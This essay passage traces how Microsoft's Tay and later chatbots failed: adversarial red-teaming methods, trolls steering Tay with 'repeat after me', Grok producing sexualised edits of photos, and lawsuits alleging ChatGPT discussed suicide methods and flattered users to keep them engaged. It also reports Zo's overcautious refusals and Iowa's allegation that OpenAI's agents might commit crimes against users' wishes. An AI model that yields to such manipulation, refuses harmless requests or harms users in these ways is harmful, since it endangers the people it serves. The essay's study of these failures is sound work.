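Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot hosting company Pandorabots, told Quartz that a bot could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything a user taught it before it could use it with everyone else. She said this had defeated several attempts organised by 4chan trolls to corrupt Mitsuku, an award-winning chatbot. Approval can stop a bot from learning something harmful from one user and later repeating it to others, but it requires staff, and a supervisor may not recognise a prejudice expressed politely.

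Pandorabots may have had the rule before 2016, and Kunze did not say that the company introduced it because of Tay. Even after Tay, Microsoft told Quartz that Zo was learning from its conversations with people, although the team rolled out new abilities methodically and had humans step in. Three years after Tay, Marshall and colleagues still treated training on users' messages as something a product team should check and clean up, and did not forbid it.

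Even without trolls, there is also a good reason to freeze a model, because changes to the model can make earlier test results worthless. Tay usefully illustrates the risk, but it fails the third test as a cause.

### Microsoft's guidelines of 2018

In November 2018 Microsoft published ten guidelines for people who build chatbots. Lili Cheng, the executive in charge of conversational AI, introduced them in a post for Microsoft (2018). She told developers to make clear that users were talking to a bot, to admit its limits, and to limit it to its purpose. A bot that takes pizza orders, for example, should avoid race, gender, religion and politics. She also wanted developers to consider whether a person should be involved when a bot could affect someone's employment, money or health.

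Cheng put the burden on the organisation that runs the bot. If the bot violates a customer's trust, she wrote, the customer may lose trust in the organisation too. She asked developers to think about how people would use a bot and to take the steps needed to prevent abuse. By her standard, looking for oversights like the one Peter Lee apologised for in 2016 is an ordinary part of design.

Microsoft's training material tells developers to filter both what users type and what the bot replies, avoid controversial subjects as far as possible, and give users a way to report abuse. The unit on cultural norms also warns that "any system that can be exploited will be exploited". Under the heading "Anticipate mischief", Microsoft's *Writing for bots* tells writers to prepare replies for people who swear at a bot or keep repeating a question to test it.

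Cheng did not mention Tay, though the guidelines read like a list of things Microsoft wished it had done with that chatbot. She credited lessons from Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, from Zo, and from as far back as a comic-strip chat program of the 1990s. That week, VentureBeat's *Microsoft's conversational AI has come a long way since Tay* presented the guidelines as part of a more cautious approach that began with the Tay scandal.

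Cheng gave a different reason, which was that customers and partners kept asking for advice. This is believable because Microsoft was selling tools for building chatbots. According to the same VentureBeat article, developers had used one of them to launch 33,000 active bots. Such a company would want its customers' bots to behave well even if Tay had never praised Hitler. But Zo was cautious largely because of Tay, so a lesson from Zo may indirectly be a lesson from Tay. The guidelines pass the first test, fail the second as written, and may or may not pass the third.

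Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a more direct and much broader admission than Lee's. IT Pro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* reported that he said at a London event for his book *Hit Refresh*, "As designers of AI, it's our responsibility."

Microsoft also set up an internal ethics board, the Aether committee, in 2017, but it could only advise. In 2018 the company added an Office of Responsible AI with the power to enforce policy. IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* calls the Tay scandal a wake-up call and traces both bodies to an article that Nadella wrote about three months later. In the remarks quoted there, the office's head, Natasha Crampton, talks about facial recognition and about explaining to customers what a product can't do, but does not mention Tay. When IT Pro interviewed her, most of the policies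 were still being piloted, with company-wide use planned for 2021.

### Paying people to behave like trolls

In adversarial testing, developers assume that somebody will try to break a chatbot, so they have testers try first, before its public release. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, developed the method for chatbots in two papers. The title of the earlier one, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), describes the procedure.

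The researchers first build a classifier to detect offensive messages. Then they pay people to write offensive messages that the classifier marks as safe. They retrain the classifier with those messages included and repeat the cycle with the improved version. The paid attackers are useful because a classifier trained on ordinary abuse tends to rely on swear words, and people quickly find insults that don't contain any.

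Suppose, as a hypothetical example of this cycle, that a classifier catches 900 out of 1,000 ordinary insults. Attackers then produce 1,000 offensive messages that it misses. It scores zero on these because the researchers kept only its mistakes. They retrain it on 800 of the messages and test it on the other 200. If the new version catches 120 of those, it has learned something about disguised insults in general, because it had never seen these ones. The attackers then start again, and the new version scores zero on the next set because that set also contains only its mistakes. The number of attempts attackers need to find each mistake is a better measure of progress than this score, and it might rise from two to six.

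The classifier also needs many harmless messages to learn from. Otherwise it could get a perfect score by calling everything offensive, and would treat people as Zo treated the bullied Muslim teenager.

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), by Xu and colleagues, extended the method from single messages to conversations. Paid workers talked to a chatbot and tried to make it say something unsafe. Attacks within a conversation are harder to defend against because a reply that is harmless by itself can be vile in context, such as "I agree with you!" after a remark that women belong in the kitchen.

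Dinan and colleagues summarise several defences that the researchers compared. The researchers cleaned the training data, added examples of good answers to offensive users, and blocked words on a banned list as the chatbot wrote. A two-stage system did best. A classifier reads the conversation, and when it detects something offensive, the software sends a prepared reply, such as a change of subject, instead of the chatbot's own.

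If a chatbot with no protection gives 40 unsafe replies to 100 hostile messages, a safety classifier that catches 90 percent of them lets four through. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 60 acceptable replies, three people get a needless change of subject. Those results are good for a private conversation but would still have caused a scandal on Tay's scale. Even if only one post in a thousand had slipped through, Tay would have published about 95 offensive posts in its 16 hours. Testing can make each reply safer, but a company also has to decide how many replies to publish and who will see them.

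Adversarial testers treat hostility as a normal condition of use, as Caroline Sinders had urged the day after Tay's launch. The trolls' conduct has no bearing on whether the chatbot passes, though this doesn't excuse them.

There is moderate evidence that Tay led researchers to test chatbots by attacking them. They adopted the method after Tay, and Dinan, who worked on the paper about it, later named a kind of failure after Tay in another paper. But security engineers had been attacking their own systems for years. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that this practice, known as red teaming, was already standard for critical security software and that the US government required it of suppliers. Chatbot researchers could have borrowed the idea without hearing of Tay, although Tay's racist output made it much easier to justify funding the work.

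### Three kinds of harm

Dinan and colleagues later sorted the harm a chatbot can do in conversation into three kinds. The Tay effect and the Eliza effect, mentioned earlier, are two of them, and the full scheme follows.

| Name | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instigator (Tay) effect | Produces harmful content itself | Tay's statement that it hated feminists |
| Yea-Sayer (Eliza) effect | Responds badly to a user's harmful content | Zo's "Heck women:(" when told that women exaggerate their problems at work |
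| Impostor effect | Gives unsafe advice where safety is at stake | A voice assistant's reply about alcohol and a strong painkiller |

In the last example, a research participant told Apple's assistant Siri that he was taking OxyContin for back pain and asked how many drinks he could have that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and he concluded that he could drink until then. The researchers judged that acting on this conclusion could have killed him. He had not tried to provoke a bad reply, and the reply contained nothing offensive.

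The scheme classifies a failure by what the system does, regardless of who provoked it. A slur can be an Instigator failure whether a troll spent an hour extracting it or the system produced it in answer to a polite question. The scheme is therefore no use for deciding how much blame the troll deserves, but it helps engineers, because different kinds of failure need different repairs. Addressing the Impostor effect, like the Eliza effect, requires a system that can recognise a dangerous conversation and respond, for instance by bringing in a human expert.

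What counts as harm can depend on the audience. Another Instigator example is a chatbot that read out a news story reporting that Santa Claus was dead, which is harmless to adults but upsetting to a small child.

Dinan and colleagues also supplied tests that researchers can run before releasing a model. They compared these tests to the routine checks programmers run on small pieces of code, and warned that such checks can reveal particular errors but never prove that there are none. They wanted the field to define safety by how well developers, users and the technology can together anticipate new threats, rather than as the absence of risk. By that definition, Microsoft's failure with Tay includes having nobody ready to notice what was happening and slow it down.

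### What companies now expect of users and models

By 2026, red teaming had become general advice for any AI system. In July of that year, MITRE added it to ATLAS as a recommended defence. MITRE's instructions cover planning, attack and repair, and recommend tests before release and throughout a system's life. Testers should examine the whole system, including the ordinary program code around the model, the permissions and the human routines. For Tay, this would have included the "repeat after me" code and whatever routines allowed staff to switch the chatbot back on by accident a week later. Developers should turn each confirmed failure into a permanent test, so that a later update doesn't bring it back.

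MITRE's advice cites Microsoft's experience of red teaming 100 generative AI products, not the 2016 chatbot Tay. By this stage, the security tradition is enough to explain the use of red teaming.

The written rules for users have become stricter. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibits people from bypassing its models' safeguards to obtain harmful output without the company's authorisation. That covers trolls, but read literally, it would also require someone like Pip's tester, who typed a hateful sentence to find out whether the filter worked, to get permission first.

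Companies do not rely on users to follow their rules. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, ranked the company's rules above instructions from developers and users. A model is therefore supposed to refuse when a user tells it to write something those rules forbid, however the user phrases the request. By contrast, xAI previously instructed Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering.

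Refusing too much is now also a recognised fault. In its system cards, the safety reports released with each Claude model, Anthropic has reported how often a model responds safely to harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones, a measure on which Zo would have done badly.

In August 2025 Anthropic also let two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end conversations with persistently abusive users after attempts at redirection had failed. Anthropic said it was unsure whether its models have interests of their own, and wanted a precaution with little downside in case abuse is bad for them. Because that was its reason, the feature's resemblance to Zo's "Bye!" isn't good evidence of Tay's influence.

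## How courts, regulators and lawmakers divided liability

Four days after Tay's launch, Matt Scherer, a lawyer writing about AI regulation, asked who should be legally responsible when a machine learns bad behaviour from the public. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, noted that the media had "overwhelmingly focused" on the people who talked to Tay and much less on those who designed it. He acknowledged that most of the stories he had looked at also stated or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen the problem.

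Scherer did not expect Tay to lead to a lawsuit, because he doubted that Zoë Quinn or Ricky Gervais would sue over tweets from a chatbot imitating a teenager. He wondered whether people would still blame whoever had "taught" later systems with more serious jobs, such as teaching or controlling weapons.

He saw some reasons to be lenient with designers. Rules of politeness vary so much between situations and cultures that programming them all in advance would be exceptionally hard, and a system that can't learn bad things from people may also be unable to learn good ones. A warning label would not have stopped Tay's trolls. But he thought blaming the public would work badly in law. It might be impossible to find out where a system had learned something. If thousands of people had each contributed a little, making any one of them pay would seem unfair, and some might not have known a machine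 was learning from them.

Scherer predicted that developers would have "some duty to safeguard against the 'corruption' of the systems they design". He added that such a duty would be hard to enforce because people in different places may build the parts of a system without coordinating, and the system's inner workings may stay secret.

In its narrow sense, the prediction concerns systems that learn from their users after release. Courts have had little occasion to rule on such systems, because Tay may not have been one and most chatbots now run on models that don't change as people use them. The prediction can also be read more broadly, to mean that the law will expect developers to plan for users who behave badly. Courts and regulators have had to consider that much more often, because some companies have continued to blame users in cases before them.

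### Why blaming the user pays in court

A company that blames users in a press statement is protecting its reputation, but the same argument in court can reduce or eliminate what it has to pay.

A company can defend itself by pleading misuse, because a maker is usually not liable for harm from a use it could not reasonably have expected. A chair maker, for example, should expect people to stand on its chairs, but not to saw through the legs. Under California's standard jury instruction, the maker must show that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that it should therefore count as the only cause of the harm, so a company there has to show more than that the user broke its rules.

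A company can also plead comparative fault, which asks the court to divide fault by percentage. Suppose a user loses money by following a chatbot's bad advice, and a jury finds the company partly at fault for a careless design and the user partly at fault for ignoring clear warnings. Under California's rule, the company pays its percentage of the loss, however small. Under the rule Florida adopted in 2023 for most negligence claims, the user recovers nothing if they bear more than half the fault.

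| User's share of the fault | Company pays under California's rule | Company pays under Florida's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 40% | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 51% | $49,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $40,000 | $0 |

If damages are $100,000 and the company's lawyers persuade a jury to raise the user's share of the blame from 50 to 51 percent, the company saves $1,000 in California and $50,000 in Florida.

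In this example the user was the person harmed. Tay's trolls harmed other people, which changes how damages are divided. Suppose a chatbot insults a woman who has never used it, and a jury values her distress at 100,000 dollars and assigns 60 percent of the fault to an anonymous troll and 40 percent to the company. Under one rule, each wrongdoer pays only its own share, so the woman gets 40,000 dollars from the company and has to find the troll to collect the rest, which she may never manage. Under another rule, she can collect the full amount from the company, which can then seek the troll's share from the troll. California applies the first rule to distress and the second to financial losses. Tay mostly caused distress, so if someone had sued Microsoft there and won, blaming trolls could have reduced what the company paid.

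American companies may also have a defence under Section 230, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Microsoft could have argued that when a user dictated a post to Tay with "repeat after me", the words were the user's. That argument would have been harder to make about the remark on Gervais and Hitler, which Tay's own software put together.

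How juries will apply these rules to chatbots is still unclear. In an article published by the law firm Crowell & Moring about California cases, the lawyer Yaghoubtil said he was particularly interested in where courts and juries would draw the line between AI companies and their end-users. He said such litigation "has not been tested".

### Lee Luda and the private messages

The scandal over Luda in South Korea resembled Tay's more closely than most, and it ended with the regulator penalising the company. The penalty was for how the company had obtained Luda's training data, not for anything users had done.

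Scatter Lab released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. As long as the scandal was about users' guides to getting sexual replies and the chatbot's racist, homophobic and ableist language, people could argue about Luda much as they had about Tay.

People then learned that Luda's language came from private conversations on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service, which people had given to two Scatter Lab apps, Science of Love and Text At. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that the company used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 people to develop and run Luda from February 2020 to January 2021. It had not deleted or encrypted the personal details in them.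 The regulator also found that Luda chose its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, so a stranger who flirted with Luda might have received a line that a real woman had once sent to her boyfriend. Verdict also mentioned an upload to GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

Some users of Science of Love prepared a lawsuit and demanded that Scatter Lab destroy the conversations. The Asia Business Daily reported in January 2021 that the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, had begun a full investigation with a visit to the company's office. On 28 April the commission found eight violations of the privacy law. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million won, totalling about 92,900 dollars, or roughly 15 cents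 for each person whose messages the company had used. The commission also ordered Scatter Lab to correct its practices.

The commission enforces privacy law, so it did not decide whether Scatter Lab should have prevented the slurs or planned for users who wanted sexual replies. But the Future of Privacy Forum reports that media coverage of the controversy led the commission to investigate. This is the clearest link between an early chatbot scandal and a legal penalty, though it is indirect, because the offensive replies drew attention to the privacy violations that the commission penalized.

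Privacy law suited the case better than any rule about offensive speech would have, because Scatter Lab owed a specific duty to a woman whose messages it had used without proper consent. A lesbian who read that Luda disliked lesbians also had a real grievance, but it would have been harder to turn into a claim for money. Trolls could not be blamed for the privacy violation, because the company had begun using the conversations about ten months before the public could talk to Luda.

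The users' lawsuit, which again concerned the use of personal data without consent, took more than four years. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court found partly in their favour, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal. In the Luda case "the training data" did lead to liability, but only because people at the company had decided to take it.

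### Air Canada's chatbot

A much smaller case led to one of the few rulings on what a chatbot told someone. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Airline employees later told him he couldn't, and he claimed the difference of 880 Canadian dollars, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

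Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure for requesting the fare, and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments on 14 February 2024. In the passage that made the case famous, the tribunal wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission" (Lenczner Slaght, 2024; Sookman, 2024).

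With the words "in effect", the tribunal was interpreting a broader and rather vague argument from Air Canada, though people often retell the case as if the airline itself had claimed that its chatbot was a person. Lenczner Slaght points out that an employee, who may not have been a lawyer, represented Air Canada, and that nobody seems to have given evidence about what kind of program the chatbot was or who designed it.

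The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded him about $650, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal avoided the problem of many hands by treating the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It did not need to decide whether a programmer, a supplier or the author of the airline's policy page was at fault, because the airline itself had given its customer the answer. The same approach would also have worked for Tay, because its posts went out on Microsoft's own account.

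The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt had asked an ordinary question in good faith, so the ruling supports holding a company responsible for mistakes its chatbot makes in normal use, such as the wrong voting information in the election test of 2026. It gives little guidance on cases where users set out to make a chatbot fail.

### Character.AI, from ruling to settlement

The next important ruling came in a lawsuit over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer in 2024. According to the complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia, he had become obsessed with chatbots on Character.AI. That October, she sued the company, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in federal court in Florida.

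One of her claims was strict liability for a defective design. Under strict liability, a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company replied that strict liability doesn't apply to a chatbot because it is software and not a tangible good.

On 21 May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to go ahead, including the product claims. She permitted claims about defects in the app's design, as distinct from claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. One design claim was that the company failed to check users' ages. The distinction matters for dividing blame between users and designers because the company can ask what a user typed to get a particular sentence, but the lack of an age check does not depend on what anyone typed.

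The ruling was narrower than some headlines implied. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit at this stage, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and considers only whether they could support a legal claim. The judge in this case did not decide whether the chatbot was defective or had contributed to the boy's death.

No jury considered either question in Garcia's case, because Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the lawsuit. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The companies settled several similar lawsuits at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that they had not disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

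A settlement is weak evidence of fault, since a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win, particularly one about a child's death. The lasting result of the case is the May 2025 ruling, which other plaintiffs can cite but other courts don't have to follow.

### OpenAI's misuse defence

In a court filing, OpenAI blamed a user more directly than Microsoft did with Tay. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they accuse the company of defective design and of failing to warn users. They plead each claim under both strict liability and negligence, so a jury that rejects one theory can still accept the other.

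In their original complaint, the parents called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with Adam and mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged more than 200 mentions by him. If the last allegation is true, it is important evidence that the death was foreseeable, because the company's software had detected the danger while there was still time to act.

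OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

OpenAI also argued that, if the death had a "cause", it was at least partly Adam's own conduct. Its filing, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, cited his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The company pointed out that its terms prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm. Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* reports that OpenAI also pleaded comparative fault and Section 230,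 and cited its rule that users under 18 need a parent's consent.

Lawyers commonly plead every available defence at the start of a case to keep the right to use each one later, so the filing doesn't show that OpenAI will ask a jury to blame Adam Raine. The same day, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to make its case respectfully. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

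OpenAI's terms of use weaken its defence of "unforeseeable use", because a company that forbids people to ask about self-harm has plainly foreseen that they will. Meta's pledge for BlenderBot 3 had the same problem. But the terms could still help OpenAI, because a jury could treat a breach of them as the user's fault and reduce the damages. In California, the jury would have to judge Adam by what a reasonably careful person of his age would have done, which should make it reluctant to assign him a large share of the fault.

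The defence about causation is more substantial. If the transcripts do show that ChatGPT referred him to help over 100 times, some of its safeguards worked much of the time, and a jury will have to weigh that against whatever else it told him. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't yet compare the two.

After the family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a child seems to be in distress. Like other companies before it, OpenAI changed its system while blaming the user. Under American rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use a later repair like this to prove earlier negligence. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear that the changes will be used against them.

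Many similar lawsuits have followed. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 of them, from Los Angeles and San Francisco (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described families who were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

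### What the states say OpenAI promised

State governments have sued on different grounds, which make the user's conduct less important. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, and Florida had sued in June. The main charge in the eight new suits is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful.

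To defend itself against that charge, OpenAI has to justify what it told the public, and can't simply say that a user broke the terms. The states even use misuse as part of their case, pointing out in their complaints that people can easily get around some of the safeguards. They also present ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways of keeping people engaged and dependent.

Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The states say such agents might commit computer crimes against their users' wishes, in which case there would be no malicious user to blame.

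No court has yet ruled on these allegations. They also draw little on Tay, and lawyers seem to have learned how to sue chatbot companies mainly by suing social media companies. Bernard and Hendrix compare the allegations with the states' claims against Meta over social media, which were settled in August 2026.

### Users who harm other people

The case for blaming a user is strongest when the user deliberately hurt someone else. A gunman attacked Florida State University in April 2025, and three lawsuits in federal court in Florida accuse OpenAI of sharing responsibility. In one of them, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT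 Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company also argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product.

OpenAI made these arguments in September and October 2026, when it asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. Their strength depends on what ChatGPT wrote. If it only supplied facts found in any library, Alex Champandard's comparison of Twitter bots to Photoshop seems fair here too. If it encouraged a man who had revealed violent plans, OpenAI's product did something a reference book can't do. The gunman's guilt is beyond doubt either way, but it doesn't settle whether the company was careless.

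The scandal over Grok's sexualised images raised the same issue on a larger scale. Around the end of 2025, users of X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok publicly posted the edited pictures, some of which sexualised children. In early January 2026, X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Elon Musk wrote that Grok generated images only at users' request.

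As Musk said, users made the requests, and those who did so to humiliate someone were clearly at fault. Tay's defenders could have said the same of the users who told it to "repeat after me". But users needed no hidden command or trick to get many of these images from Grok, because xAI had given the public a tool that accepted plain requests to undress people.

Regulators focused on the tool and the company that offered it. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had met its legal duties to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. California's attorney general announced an inquiry two days later and soon ordered xAI to stop producing and distributing such images. On 26 January the European Commission began examining whether X had properly assessed the risks before releasing Grok's features in the European Union. Opening these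 investigations did not establish fault, but the regulators were clearly unwilling to hold users alone responsible.

X's response undercut its first explanation. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on the site, and on 14 January said it had stopped Grok on the site from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. If the company could do that within weeks, it could presumably have done it before the release.

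The US Take It Down Act of 2025 divides duties between users and platforms. A person who knowingly publishes intimate images without consent commits a crime, even if AI made the images, and a platform must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't set safety standards for companies that build image generators, perhaps because its drafters pictured a person making an image with one company's tool and posting it on another company's site. With Grok, related companies ran the tool and the site, and the chatbot posted the images from its own account.

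### Laws that plan for bad users

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and manage the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. By this standard, it is not enough for a provider to say that people weren't supposed to use the system that way.

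The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes such as hiring, education and credit, so a chatbot made for entertainment, like Tay, would normally be exempt. The Act is taking effect in stages. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. A provider that breaks the Act may be fined, but the fine does not compensate people its system has harmed.

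The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation. National laws based on it are due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles the argument that Character Technologies lost in Florida. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it and what effect its ability to keep learning after release may have.

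On this last point, the directive comes close to Scherer's prediction. According to its introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky had argued for much the same principle after Tay. The directive doesn't mention Tay, and a general concern about software and AI is enough to explain the provision.

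The directive also treats a troll's fault differently from an injured user's. Suppose a troll teaches a health chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, and a patient who follows the advice suffers harm valued at 100,000 euros. Even if the troll deserves 60 percent of the blame, the manufacturer of a defective chatbot owes the patient the full amount, though it may try to recover some of it from the troll. But if the patient's own fault contributed to the injury, a court may reduce the award or refuse it.

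The directive would not have helped the people Tay insulted. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files, which an offensive tweet would rarely cause.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out the argument that the Canadian tribunal understood Air Canada to be making. It also prevents companies from defending such cases with Andreas Matthias's idea of a responsibility gap, which holds that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be justly blamed.

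But AB 316 expressly leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. A company in California can still blame the user, though it can no longer blame the AI itself, so the law doesn't rule out OpenAI's misuse defence in the Raine case. It may even make such defences more common, since defendants have one fewer alternative.

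Congress has not set a national rule on liability. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI systems by 4 December 2026, but none is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

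The proposal that bears most directly on blame is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Someone whom a chatbot defamed without being asked to would have a good argument under such a rule. The case is harder if a troll asked for the defamatory post, because the troll intended it but the developer did not. Unless lawmakers specify whose intention counts, courts would have to decide whether posts like those that trolls dictated to Tay were "unintended".

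## How the failures entered the dispute over near-term and catastrophic risk

People who worry about AI fall roughly into two camps. One focuses on present harms, such as discrimination and abuse, and usually calls its subject AI ethics. The other focuses on possible disasters, up to human extinction, and usually calls its subject AI safety. They have quarrelled for years over which dangers deserve attention and money. Because Tay was an early and famous failure, the argument over who was to blame for it may have helped to divide them.

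There is little sign that early chatbot failures entered the dispute over near-term and catastrophic risk. Several texts that shaped the dispute don't mention Tay. Writers on both sides mostly blame the companies when a chatbot fails, but they disagree about what kind of fault it is. Those who write about present harms tend to think the company could have built or released the chatbot differently and chose not to. Those who write about catastrophic risk tend to think the company didn't know how to control the chatbot and won't know how to control a more powerful system either.

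### Choices or warnings

In their well-known 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that language models string together patterns from enormous collections of web text, including its prejudices, and that developers should select and document that text more carefully. On this view, a racist reply starts with someone's decision about which text to collect.

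Two years later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, cited the four researchers' paper in an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. The four objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, answering that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations". *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* quotes their demand that "builders of these systems should be made accountable for the outputs produced".

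Experts whose research was cited in the letter calling for an AI pause agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking synthetic images and text. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed the rest, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

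Their objection concerns blame as well as priorities. People who think of a chatbot as a mind that might escape its makers' control may pay less attention to what the makers decided. Readers of the "baby robot" stories about Tay perhaps did this. Under the four authors' rule, Microsoft would be accountable for everything Tay posted, whoever prompted it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put Tay to a different use within months of its failure. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, listed 16 AI failures since 1959, ending with a system that was supposed to converse on Twitter and "became verbally abusive". (The second author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, seems to be a joke about the company's spelling checker.)

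Yampolskiy did not think that Tay itself was dangerous, though some Twitter users had compared it to Skynet. He concluded from the list of failures that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. A chatbot's failure may hurt people's feelings, but they get over it, he argued, whereas a single failure of an AI far more intelligent than people might be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery.

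The list is weak evidence for so large a conclusion. Yampolskiy saw an exponential trend in it, and ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 and 2016. But companies were releasing many more AI systems by then, and anyone compiling a list in 2016 would have remembered recent stories best. One entry is minor, a Go program's loss of a single game to a world champion. Tay probably posted most of its worst remarks because users told it to repeat them, which would make it a poor example of a machine beyond its makers' control.

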